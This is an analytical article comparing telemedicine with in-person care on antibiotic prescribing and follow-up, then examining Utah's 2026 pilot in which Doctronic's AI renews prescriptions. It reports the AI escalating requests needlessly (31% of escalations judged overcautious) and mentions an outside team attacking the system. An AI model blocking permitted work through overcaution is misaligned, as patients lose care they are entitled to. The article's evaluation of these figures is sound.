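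The first results were reassuring. RAND's *Antibiotics Prescribed as Often During Telemedicine Appointments as During Face-to-Face Examinations* (2015) compared about 1,700 telemedicine visits for respiratory illness with care in doctors' offices and found similar rates of antibiotic prescribing. Several of the same researchers then examined particular decisions in *Access and Quality of Care in Direct-To-Consumer Telemedicine* (Uscher-Pines, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2015). They used claims from a health plan for Californian public employees, 3,043 of whom had made 4,657 visits to Teladoc, a large direct-to-consumer company. Teladoc's doctors ordered a strep test for only 3% of patients with a sore throat, compared with 50% in doctors' offices. They avoided antibiotics in 16.7% of bronchitis cases, compared with 27.9% in offices, so both groups prescribed far too many. For back pain, they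 avoided unnecessary scans in 88% of cases, compared with 79% in offices, a difference that could be due to chance.

The strep result agrees with what simulated patients found at other companies, where doctors often failed to order tests. But it comes from very few people. In *Antibiotic prescribing for acute infections in synchronous telehealth consultations*, a review of 13 studies, Bakhit, Baillie and colleagues (2021) report that four Teladoc patients had the test.

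*Quality Of Care For Acute Respiratory Infections During Direct-To-Consumer Telemedicine Visits* (Shi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2018) matched 38,839 telemedicine visits by adults in 2015 and 2016 with 942,613 primary care visits and 186,016 urgent care visits. Rates of antibiotic use were similar in all three settings, as was the share of prescribing decisions that followed guidelines. But the telemedicine doctors tested far fewer patients for strep, and their patients were more likely to have a follow-up visit.

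Similar antibiotic rates don't mean the right patients got the drugs. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people with a sore throat have strep. If the test is perfect, a doctor who tests them all and treats those 30 makes no mistakes. A doctor who can't test and picks 30 people at random will treat about 9 of those with strep, miss the other 21, and give 21 people a drug they don't need. The prescribing rate is 30% in both cases. Real doctors do better than chance because they ask about symptoms, but a claims study that counts only prescriptions can't show how much better.

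The children's results were worse. CIDRAP News' *Study finds high rate of antibiotic prescribing in kids' telemedicine visits* describes a 2019 study in which the paediatrician Kristin Ray and colleagues matched 4,604 direct-to-consumer (DTC) telemedicine visits with 38,408 urgent care and 485,201 primary care visits. Children got antibiotics at 52% of DTC visits, 42% of urgent care visits and 31% of primary care visits. Treatment followed the guidelines in 59%, 67% and 78% of visits respectively. Most of the difference came from antibiotics prescribed for viral infections. Reports disagree on how often DTC doctors made this mistake. CIDRAP News gives 56%, while MDedge reports that they correctly withheld antibiotics in 54% of such visits, which implies an error rate of 46%. Both figures are more than twice the 20% in primary care.

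The University of Michigan's *Virtual “urgent care” may lead to higher rates of downstream follow-up care* reports that Li and colleagues (2021) compared more than 28,700 direct-to-consumer telemedicine visits for respiratory infections with more than 57,400 in-person visits between 2016 and 2019. Within a week, 10.3% of the telemedicine patients had another visit, compared with 5.9% of the in-person patients.

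| Patients | Years | Antibiotics, DTC and primary care | Strep test, DTC and in person | Seen again, DTC and in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teladoc, adults | 2012–13 | 83% and 72% (bronchitis only) | 3% and 50% | – |
| Adults | 2015–16 | 52% and 53% | 4% and 68% | 3% and 0.5% within two days |
| Children | 2015–16 | 52% and 31% | 1% and 67% | 5% and 1% within two days |
| Li's patients | 2016–19 | – | – | 10.3% and 5.9% within a week |

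Follow-up visits are hard to interpret. By Li's figures, about 44 more people per 1,000 needed another visit after using the online service than after in-person care, and some of these extra visits may have followed a missed problem, others a sensible referral. Nearly 900 of every 1,000 online patients needed nothing further. TechTarget's *Acute Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth Leads To More Follow-Up Care* reports that emergency visits were slightly less common among the online patients, at 0.5% compared with 0.6%.

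*Outcomes of In-Person and Telehealth Ambulatory Encounters During COVID-19* found more follow-up after telehealth than after in-person visits for acute illness, but not for chronic conditions. The extra follow-up was mostly for respiratory infections, and some of those patients may have needed only a COVID test, so it doesn't necessarily indicate mistakes in the first visit. If doctors record which follow-up visits they asked for, a service can count the others separately, and those are more likely to reveal a mistake.

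### Why children did worse than adults

Ray and colleagues suggested several reasons for the high prescribing to children. Small children can't describe their symptoms, and a doctor can't look into an ear through a screen. DTC doctors also may not specialise in children and usually don't have the child's records, so they may prescribe as a precaution.

All of this is plausible, but it doesn't explain why adults and children received antibiotics at the same rate online. *Impact of Remote Consultations on Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Health Care* (Han, Greenfield and colleagues, 2020) lists a DTC prescribing rate of 52% in both studies, but an in-person rate of 53% for adults and 31% for children. DTC care compared worse for children mainly because their usual doctors were more careful with antibiotics than adults' doctors were.

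How well a service compares therefore depends on the standard of the care it replaces. The DTC service gave antibiotics to 10 more children in every 100 than urgent care did, and 21 more than primary care did. A service should be compared with whatever the family would otherwise have used, which may be urgent care on a Sunday evening but their own doctor on a Monday morning. If the family would otherwise have waited at home for a cold to get better, even a service that prescribed perfectly could increase antibiotic use.

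### Remote visits with an ordinary practice

In those studies, the online doctor was both remote and a stranger to the patient. *Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors* (Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues, 2024) compared only remote visits. It used 2022 claims to match 14,202 children's visits to primary care practices with 14,627 visits to direct-to-consumer (DTC) companies. The children got antibiotics after 28.9% of the primary care visits and 37.2% of the DTC visits. They had another visit within two days after 5.0% of the primary care visits and 8.0% of the DTC visits.

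Yet a common quality measure showed no difference. In both groups, about 20% of treatment decisions broke the guidelines for the diagnosis the doctor had recorded. But DTC doctors recorded an illness that may need antibiotics at 28.4% of visits, compared with 19.0% in primary care. They may have seen sicker children or chosen diagnoses that fitted the prescriptions. Claims data can't show which, so anyone monitoring a service should track the overall antibiotic rate as well as the share of decisions that follow the guidelines.

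The strongest recent comparison with in-person care also concerns children. Ray, Wittman and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Telemedicine vs In-Person Antibiotic Prescribing for Pediatric Respiratory Tract Infections*, analysed 449,630 visits to 694 US primary care practices in 2023. Children got antibiotics at 34.6% of remote visits and 46.8% of in-person visits, the reverse of what the 2019 study had found for DTC companies. (The in-person figure is higher than the 31% in the earlier study at least partly because the two studies counted different illnesses, so percentages from one can't be set against the other.)

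The two groups of children were very different to begin with. Only 14.4% of the remote visits took place in the Northeast, compared with 59% of the in-person visits. To correct for this, the researchers first estimated from each child's age, region, health and past care how likely a remote visit was. They then gave every visit a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ probability of the channel the child actually used

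If one in 100 visits by a certain kind of child is remote, each of those remote visits counts as 100 and each in-person visit as about 1.01. After weighting, the 1,653 remote visits in the Northeast made up 57% of the remote group. The weighting made the groups similar on most of the characteristics the researchers had recorded, but it also meant that a small number of unusual visits largely determined the result. This helps to explain why the 34.6% estimate is so uncertain (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 42.3%) despite the 11,482 remote visits.

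Remote doctors diagnosed ear infections at 11.0% of children's visits, compared with 26.3% in person, but they diagnosed sinusitis at 14.7%, compared with 4.9% in person. A doctor has to see the eardrum to diagnose an ear infection, but can diagnose sinusitis mostly by asking about symptoms. If the two groups of children had the same illnesses, remote doctors missed ear infections, in-person doctors diagnosed too many, or both. Few of the undiagnosed children seem to have needed an antibiotic later, since 2.9% of the remote group got one over the next 3 to 14 days, compared with 3.7% of the in-person group. But the data did not include urgent care or emergency departments, where some parents may have taken their children instead.

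In the study by Ray and colleagues, another primary care visit followed within two weeks in 14.5% of remote cases and 8.6% of in-person cases. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 11.8 percentage points, so an increase is much more likely than not. The study's conclusion that remote visits did not lead to more follow-up is therefore too confident.

Other recent work on antibiotics has had similar findings. *Prevalence of Antibiotic Prescribing for Acute Respiratory Tract Infection* (2025) found that trainee GPs in Australia were more likely to prescribe them in person for sore throats, colds and ear infections, and about equally likely for sinusitis and bronchitis. *Uses of Virtual Care in Primary Care* (2025), a review, found that most studies reported similar or lower prescribing in virtual care, except in direct-to-consumer telemedicine. Almost none of this evidence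 is randomised. Bakhit and colleagues found a single trial, from Scotland in 2002, in which 19.3% of patients got antibiotics after a phone consultation and 16.0% after a face-to-face one. The trial had fewer than 400 patients, too few to show which type of consultation led to more prescribing.

### What two health systems found

For adults, the Kaiser records give the fullest picture of remote visits with doctors who mostly knew the patient or at least had the full record. Reed and colleagues adjusted these figures for age, diagnosis, chronic illness and many other differences:

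| | Office | Video | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any drug prescribed | 51.9% | 38.6% | 34.7% |
| Antibiotic prescribed | 13.5% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| Laboratory test or scan ordered | 59.3% | 29.2% | 27.3% |
| Office visit within 7 days | 24.5% | 25.4% | 26.0% |
| Emergency visit within 7 days | 1.30% | 1.23% | 1.37% |
| Hospital stay within 7 days | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0.22% |

The last two rows are reassuring about acute danger, but the video figures are less reassuring than they look. There were only 20,115 video visits, so the true rate of hospital stays could have been as high as 0.32%, about 40% above the office rate.

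The third row matters more for incidental detection. Doctors ordered tests half as often when they saw the patient remotely. For every 1,000 visits, about 300 fewer led to a test or scan, while only about 9 more patients came into the office over the following week, so few patients seem to have made up the missing tests in that time. Some of those tests were surely unnecessary, and some patients will have chosen video because they didn't expect to need one. But if a few of the tests would have revealed early kidney disease, a seven-day follow-up wouldn't show the missed diagnoses. The study also left out routine physicals, which Kaiser offered only in person and which are most likely to turn up something unexpected.

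Baughman, Jabbarpour and colleagues (2022) looked at longer-term care in *Comparison of Quality Performance Measures*, which compared 526,874 patients of a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland on 16 standard measures between March 2020 and November 2021. Patients who had used telemedicine did better than office-only patients on 11 measures, worse on 3 and about the same on 2. Among patients with diabetes, 82.6% of telemedicine users had a kidney test, compared with 73.3% of office-only patients. For breast cancer screening, the figures were 66.1% and 49.2%. A smaller share of telemedicine users received some medicines, such as drugs to prevent blood clots in people with heart disease (64.9% against 71.6%). The paper reports that telemedicine users did better on colon cancer screening, but the percentages in its table show the opposite, so one of the 11 favorable results is in doubt.

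These results are weak evidence about replacing visits, because 96% of the telemedicine users also went to the office and only 4,943 patients had telemedicine alone. The researchers could not adjust for the number of visits, and they suggest that telemedicine users may have had more of them. That could easily explain the difference. If each visit gives a woman a 30% chance of booking an overdue mammogram (an invented figure), 51% will have booked after two visits and 66% after three, a difference about as large as the gap in breast screening. The study is good evidence that adding video visits to ordinary care does not harm preventive care. A company citing it in support of an online-only service would need the results for the 4,943 patients who had telemedicine alone.

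### Records, continuity or the doctor

Remote visits seem to go better when the patient's own practice provides them. In Ontario, for example, patients who consulted an outside doctor remotely were more likely to end up in an emergency department, so who provides the visit appears to matter more than the distance. A practice's doctors have the patient's history and an examination room, but they may also have different training, and they are less likely to depend on patient ratings or on the number of visits they complete. None of these studies isolated the effect of any one of these differences.

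The closest comparison comes from a small telemedicine study. Michigan Medicine's *Hospital-affiliated doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics through telehealth than third-party physicians* describes an on-demand service for employees of an academic health system, staffed partly by the system's own emergency physicians and partly by an outside contractor's doctors. Medical Xpress reports that in more than 250 visits, the contractor's doctors prescribed antibiotics for 37% of respiratory infections, compared with 18% for the system's own doctors.

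Both groups treated the same kind of patient through the same channel. The emergency physicians are unlikely to have known many of these patients personally, so continuity probably does not explain why they prescribed half as often. The difference might come from their training, their employer's rules or access to the patients' records. Wittman and colleagues also cite a study in which the same emergency clinicians worked both in person and remotely, and prescribed antibiotics at similar rates in the two settings. In the primary care practices in their own data, paediatricians broke the guidelines in 13.6% of remote decisions and family doctors in 25.4%.

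For antibiotics, the choice of doctor seems to matter at least as much as whether the doctor knows the patient. This is encouraging for direct-to-consumer companies, which can train their doctors more easily than they can give every customer a familiar one. The same may not be true of incidental detection, because a doctor who has never met a patient won't notice that the patient has lost weight. Shared records might help if they include earlier weights and the service obtains a new one. A company could measure the value of shared records by giving its doctors the patient's history in a random half of visits.

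### What claims data cannot see

Insurance claims cover only care billed to an insurer. Patients often pay direct-to-consumer companies themselves, and the University of Michigan notes that researchers may then have no data. These studies included only companies that insurers had agreed to pay for, and those may have been the better ones.

A more fundamental limit is that a problem nobody noticed produces no bill. Imagine two groups of 100,000 people, each with 100 undiscovered cancers. One group renews prescriptions in person and the other online. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that in-person visits lead to the discovery of 40 of the cancers and online visits to 10, and that all the others come to light within three years. If 10% of cancers found straight away have reached a late stage, compared with 40% of those found later, the records would show this:

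| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found within a month | 40 | 10 |
| Cancers found within three years | 100 | 100 |
| Late-stage cancers | 28 | 37 |

After a month, the online group looks healthier and costs less because it has had fewer diagnoses, biopsies and operations. After three years, both groups have had the same number of cancers, but the online group has been harmed because nine more of its patients had their cancer found late. Even then, ordinary insurance claims would not show this harm clearly, because they usually don't record the cancer's stage. Every study of respiratory infections described above tracked outcomes for a month or less.

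Over three years of follow-up, many people switch insurer, change channel or use both channels. Researchers should therefore compare people by the channel they started with. Otherwise, a man who renews online for two years and then sees a doctor because he is coughing blood will count as an in-person patient when his cancer is found.

### Measures that could reveal late harm

To find the nine late cancers, a service would have to link its list of patients to a cancer registry, which records the stage at diagnosis. It should count late-stage cancers per 100,000 patients rather than the share of cancers that are late-stage. If in-person examinations also find many harmless cancers, that share will fall even when nobody benefits. Survival time after diagnosis is misleading too, since finding a cancer a year earlier adds a year to it even if the patient dies on the same day as they otherwise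 would have.

Few services are large enough for this. Researchers would need about 420 cancers from each channel to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 28 and 37 late-stage cancers in every 100. At the rate in the example, that means more than 400,000 patients per channel. An insurer or a national health service could run such a comparison, but a start-up could not. The same size limit applies to other late outcomes worth counting, such as strokes in people whose irregular pulse nobody had recorded, or kidney failure in patients who had gone years without a blood test.

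Overdue tests give a much earlier warning. A service that renews ACE inhibitors could report every month what share of its patients have had no potassium or kidney test in the past year, and compare this with local clinics. Some of Baughman and colleagues' measures would work the same way for diabetes. About 310 patients in each channel would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one they found in kidney testing. An overdue test isn't itself a harm, and a service could improve its figures by ordering tests that nobody reads, so it should also count how many abnormal results led to a change in treatment.

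Test dates can't show problems that no routine test covers. To find these, the service could invite random samples of its online patients and of patients who still renew in person to an in-person check, then count what the nurse finds, such as high blood pressure, an irregular pulse or a suspicious mole. If 5% of the online patients and 2% of the others had undiagnosed high blood pressure, checking about 600 people from each group would usually be enough to show the difference, and the service would have the result within weeks instead of years. The people who ignore the invitation may have the most undiagnosed problems, so the service should phone some of them and ask when anyone last took their blood pressure.

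## An AI that renews prescriptions: the Utah pilot

Utah was the first US state to let an AI renew prescriptions. Its pilot is still small enough that someone could phone every patient. Doctronic, which runs the pilot, received 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, and its AI completed fewer than 600. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained these figures and the public radio station KUER published them in October, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

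The pilot runs under the state's regulatory sandbox. State officials and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025, and the company began renewing prescriptions in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). Normally only a licensed professional may authorise a renewal. Utah's licensing division promised not to take action against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, or against doctors merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the company keeps to the agreement.

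### From the identity check to the pharmacy

The procedure comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title. A patient creates an account and proves his identity through an outside company such as CLEAR or ID.me, so that he can't collect extra tablets by opening several accounts. He photographs his pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and compares the name with his. Doctronic then requests his fill record from Surescripts, a national prescription network. If the record contains a newer prescription with a different dose, a Utah clinician takes over.

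Next, the AI asks him why he takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, new illnesses and symptoms, and whether he has had the blood tests the drug requires. A commercial database, First Databank, screens for interactions and contraindications, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*.

If the AI finds no cause for concern, it sends his pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. The order is labeled as coming from an AI, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The AI refers uncertain cases to a doctor, and he can ask for one at any time. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals he has to see a clinician in person or remotely.

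He pays $4 per renewal. The company says the fee covers identity verification and retrieving records, according to Medical Economics (2026), although under the agreement patients were to pay nothing for verification.

Doctronic's list includes the ACE inhibitor lisinopril, so the 68-year-old man with diabetes could renew his tablets this way. This is what would become of the checks in his visit:

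| In the visit | With Doctronic |
|---|---|
| Name and date of birth | An outside company verifies his identity |
| Pulse; seated and standing blood pressure | Nobody measures them |
| Overdue blood tests | The AI asks whether he has had them, but the fill record has no results |
| Ibuprofen from the supermarket | The AI asks about other medicines |
| Salt substitute | Comes up only if he thinks of it as a supplement |
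| Cough | The AI asks about side effects |
| Weight loss, low mood | Nobody sees him |
| Chest tightness | The AI asks about symptoms related to the drug and his condition |
| Referral to a heart clinic | A Doctronic doctor would have to arrange it after an escalation |

The pilot checks doses and eligibility better than most of the online questionnaires described earlier. For example, its drug list includes both sildenafil and nitroglycerin, so a man who requests sildenafil can't easily hide that he has been collecting nitroglycerin, which is dangerous to combine with it. It also checks identity more strictly than a receptionist does.

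The AI still relies on the patient's own answers for anything a pharmacy didn't dispense. According to minutes published by the State of Utah, Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the state's medical licensing board, warned at a board meeting that a patient may leave out part of his history, deliberately or not. The list of drugs the AI can renew includes donepezil and memantine, which treat Alzheimer's disease. Some people who take them will not remember a new symptom, so a doctor would normally ask whoever came with them.

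Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) raises problems that pharmacists would notice. People who are uncomfortable online may be unable to use the service. Others discover that their prescription has run out only when they reach the counter, and the AI can't help them unless they leave and start a request. Unlike a pharmacist, the AI also cannot take a customer's blood pressure before he gets more lisinopril.

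### The drugs on the list

The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, from vitamin E to treatments for heart failure. In a later memorandum, the state's AI office says the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the drug list. The list includes four ACE inhibitors, which call for yearly blood tests, and spironolactone, which like them can raise potassium. It also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors dose using blood tests. If these drugs don't count as requiring routine monitoring, the exclusion protects fewer people than its wording suggests.

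### Three phases of review

Doctors check the AI's decisions in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Press accounts differ on how many of the AI's decisions doctors would review. Medical Economics reported that they would review the first 250 in each drug class. HLTH (2026) reported that they would review the first 250 refills, then a 10% sample, then random cases. With nine classes, the per-class rule would require doctors to check up to 2,250 decisions in advance instead of 250.

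Both versions may be accurate, because the AI office's director can amend the plan in writing, and Nonalgorithmic was still reporting the stricter version in November. Under the stricter version, at most two classes can have reached 250 completed renewals by September, while under the signed version the whole pilot could have left Phase One by then. Without knowing which rule applied, a reader can't tell how many of the 600 renewals reached a pharmacy before a doctor had seen them.

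The agreement also specifies what to measure. Phase One measures the share of requests the AI approves, how often its decisions match doctors' decisions, and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, how long a renewal takes, and how satisfied patients are. None of these measures would reveal an undetected irregular pulse or high potassium level.

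### The medical board objects

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which advises the licensing division, had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. Its members argued that a clinician has to reassess the patient at every refill, adjusting the dose and checking for side effects and new interactions. They wrote that without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

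The board gave no figures. But Smith later said in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that patients' history or situation has often changed when they return for a visit after six months. Other doctors' groups agreed. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that renewals are often more complex than they first appear.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal in Phase One, so they considered the pilot to be operating safely already. They promised that Phase Two would begin only after the AI had proved consistently safe.

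This answers the objection for Phase One only. The board was worried about a system designed to work without a doctor's approval, and results from Phase One can't show how the system will perform once that approval is no longer required. One critic interviewed for KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) wanted the state to suspend and redesign the pilot, partly so that it would produce usable long-term information.

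### A full record or a fill record

The state gave a fuller answer in May, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full health record before renewing a prescription. The memorandum acknowledged that a fill record leaves out information a full record may contain, such as kidney and liver tests, blood pressure over time, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, or a bad reaction to a single dose. A full record may also include a hospital's note that a doctor has stopped a drug, even though the drug can still look current in the fill record.

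The office argues against requiring the full record on the grounds that many ordinary renewals rest on no more information than Doctronic has. In a busy practice, a covering clinician may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies refill long-term drugs for patients whose earlier records they can't see. Utah pharmacists may use the pharmacy's own records to dispense an emergency refill, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. Requiring the full record would therefore hold the AI to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

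It would also keep some people out. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also cites research linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Some of those patients stop taking them because renewing the prescription is too much trouble.

But the office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. An emergency doctor with little information can examine the patient, and a pharmacist may remember him, but the AI can do neither. The office also accepts that the pilot treats long-term illness, where missing information matters most because the right dose depends on how the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed. An emergency refill is a stopgap, whereas a patient could use Doctronic repeatedly.

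The 22.1% figure is weaker support than it seems, because it includes healthy people who take no medicines, and Doctronic can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed. The strictest option the office considered would have excluded people without a record only if they declined a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician. People without a regular doctor have the most to gain from easy renewals, but they also have the most to lose from a missed check, since nobody else is likely to order the blood test.

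The office chose a middle option. Doctronic would recommend that patients share their record or book the free appointment, and would ask patients who declined both to say why. Those patients could still get their renewal. Their answers would at least show how many people a compulsory check would keep away, and why.

### How the visits came back

The office justified this choice partly by saying that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most. A page later, it proposed rules for several drugs still on the list:

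| Drug | Proposed condition for renewal by the AI | Proposed visits to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel (prevent blood clots) | Questions about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers and operations before every refill; current test results on file | Around day 90, then twice a year |
| Prednisone, long term (a steroid) | No renewal of short courses with a falling dose | Day 60, then every three months |
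| Chlorthalidone (a diuretic for blood pressure) | Blood test of salts and kidney function within 30 days of the first refill | Day 90 |
| Flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) | Removed from the list | – |

For the clot-preventing drugs, a single worrying answer would send the request to a doctor, and the first refill would last only 30 days. At the prednisone visits, the doctor would consider the patient's blood sugar, bones and adrenal glands, because the drug can cause problems with all three over time.

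Under these rules, someone taking apixaban would see a doctor about twice in the first year, as often as the man who renews his ACE inhibitor every six months. Someone on long-term prednisone would see one four times. For these drugs, the AI would replace only the paperwork between visits. Someone would also have to supply the test results, so for apixaban and chlorthalidone the office was in effect requiring part of the full record it had just decided not to require.

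The proposals are sensible, but they address drugs that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had criticised in public and leave out similar ones. Patients on chlorthalidone would need a blood test, but the office proposed none for spironolactone or the ACE inhibitors. Ticagrelor also raises the risk of bleeding and is on the original list, but it is not among the drugs that would need the extra questions. The office also doesn't say whether the visits must be in person, and a video call would not reveal an irregular pulse.

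By July the state had removed several drugs from the pilot, including one for irregular heartbeats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Critics still worried about blood thinners, because a patient may develop a stomach ulcer between renewals.

### What the first five months showed

The state published its first results in May, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* summarise them. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases, and at least one of two doctors agreed in 97%. Doctors considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. If the two agreement rates refer only to recommended renewals, then out of every 100 requests:

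| AI's decision | Doctors' opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor disagreed, second agreed | 4 |
| Renew | Both disagreed | 2 |
| Escalate | Reasonable | 19 |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 9 |

The AI therefore sent cases to a doctor needlessly about four times as often as it recommended a renewal that two doctors opposed. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, has also called the system overly cautious. That ratio is reasonable if a needless escalation takes a few minutes of a doctor's time and a wrong renewal can put someone in hospital.

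Doctronic prefers the 97% figure, which relies on a generous definition of agreement. According to the state's April letter, a case gets further review when the first doctor and the AI disagree. If the second doctors saw only those cases, their opinions could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the company had required both doctors to approve, the rate could have been at most 91%.

The figures also suggest that something about particular requests worried the doctors, and that their objections were not just differences of taste. Both doctors objected to 3% of renewals, about a third of the 9% that the first doctor objected to. If each had objected to 9% at random, they would both have objected to fewer than 1%.

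Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the reviewers worked for Doctronic and that the sample was small. If the reviewers read only the file the AI had put together, they also lacked any information it had missed. Doctronic's original proposal cited the 99.2% agreement on treatment from the company's own urgent-care study, but that study dealt with new complaints, not renewals.

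### January to September

The figures KUER published in October cover four more months. Fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests (at most 26%) led to renewals, whereas the AI had recommended renewal for 72% in the earlier results. The most likely explanation is that the 72% counts only requests that reached a decision. If the AI kept recommending renewal at that rate, 600 renewals would correspond to about 830 decisions, and nearly 1,500 requests would have ended before a decision.

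Some of those patients may have asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, failed the identity check or given up. The totals don't show how many then got their tablets from a doctor and how many went without. The people running the pilot should find out, because it is intended to help patients who have trouble getting renewals.

In 13 of 600 renewals, about 2%, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. The rate was much the same in the first five months. If doctors review 5–10% of renewals in Phase Three, they can expect to see only about one of 13 such cases, and the chance that they see none is between 25% and 51% (0.9¹³ and 0.95¹³). With thousands of renewals a month, a sample would still measure the overall error rate well, but most of the patients in such cases would keep taking a drug that two doctors would have questioned.

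The state's safety checks have covered more than concordance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, reports that an outside team deliberately attacked the system and found possible weaknesses. State officials concluded that the safeguards protected ordinary users well enough and that hard limits prevented the system from supplying controlled substances. Doctronic itself used a published risk scale to analyse the disagreements between doctors and the AI, and rated those reported up to then as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The officials did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

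### What zero reported harms can rule out

Doctronic says that no patient has come to harm, but fewer than 600 renewals can't rule out a serious problem. The limit of 3 ÷ *n* that applied to test cases, which statisticians call the rule of three, also applies to renewals. After 600 renewals without harm, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 0.5% per renewal. A patient who renews every 90 days would face that risk about four times a year, for a yearly risk of about 2%.

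The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed every harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a man who has a stroke may never tell the company that renewed his tablets, and the hospital may not know that an AI was involved. If the company hears of only a share *s* of harms, then

highest plausible rate of harm ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*)

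| Renewals with no reported harm | Company hears of every harm | Company hears of one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |

At fewer than 70 renewals a month, the pilot would take almost four years to reach 3,000. The state can improve *s* much sooner by phoning all of the patients, asking whether they have been in hospital since the renewal and when they last had a blood test, and comparing their answers with those of people who renewed at an ordinary practice.

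The zero also includes renewals that a doctor approved first, where the patient was relying on both the AI and the doctor. Only renewals that reached the pharmacy without prior approval test what the AI does alone, and there are fewer than 600 of them. If there were 350, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.9%, even with perfect reporting.

### Who answers for a mistake

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain about a named person with a licence and malpractice insurance. With an AI, responsibility could lie with the developer, the doctor who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms, as Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine in August. Nonalgorithmic summarises their commentary, which also raises the problem of missing test results: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system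 does not see."

The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue Doctronic, but the company's terms of service make that harder. Under the terms the AI office reviewed in May, the company could not be liable for malpractice, and its services created no doctor–patient relationship. The terms also limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. For someone paying $4 a month, the limit would be $200, far less than an American hospital stay costs.

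Officials proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. The August commentary still described terms that denied a doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. Either the company had not made the changes, or the commentary relied on an older version of the terms.

The state removed another protection by exempting the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic must log every decision for review, so the evidence should exist, but an injured patient may find it harder to get. The patient's own doctor may also have no record of what the AI asked or renewed, which could make the next routine visit less useful.

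Michelle Mello of Stanford raised the same concern about liability in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a March commentary in JAMA Health Forum. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Mello thought the pilot could be a promising way to improve access, but warned that patients would lose an opportunity for preventive care. The state had no plans for an independent evaluation at the time, but has since begun one with 10 volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

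Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI. No one knows how courts would divide the blame, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", as Mello put it in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Mello considers most of the drugs on the list low-risk and worries more that each approved use of AI will make the next one easier to approve.

Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes another legal and ethical commentary, which also identifies possible benefits in carefully defined settings, particularly if more people with long-term illnesses keep taking their medicines. The main academic critics have raised objections about the information the AI has, the drugs on its list and who is liable when it is wrong, but they have not argued that an AI should never renew a prescription.

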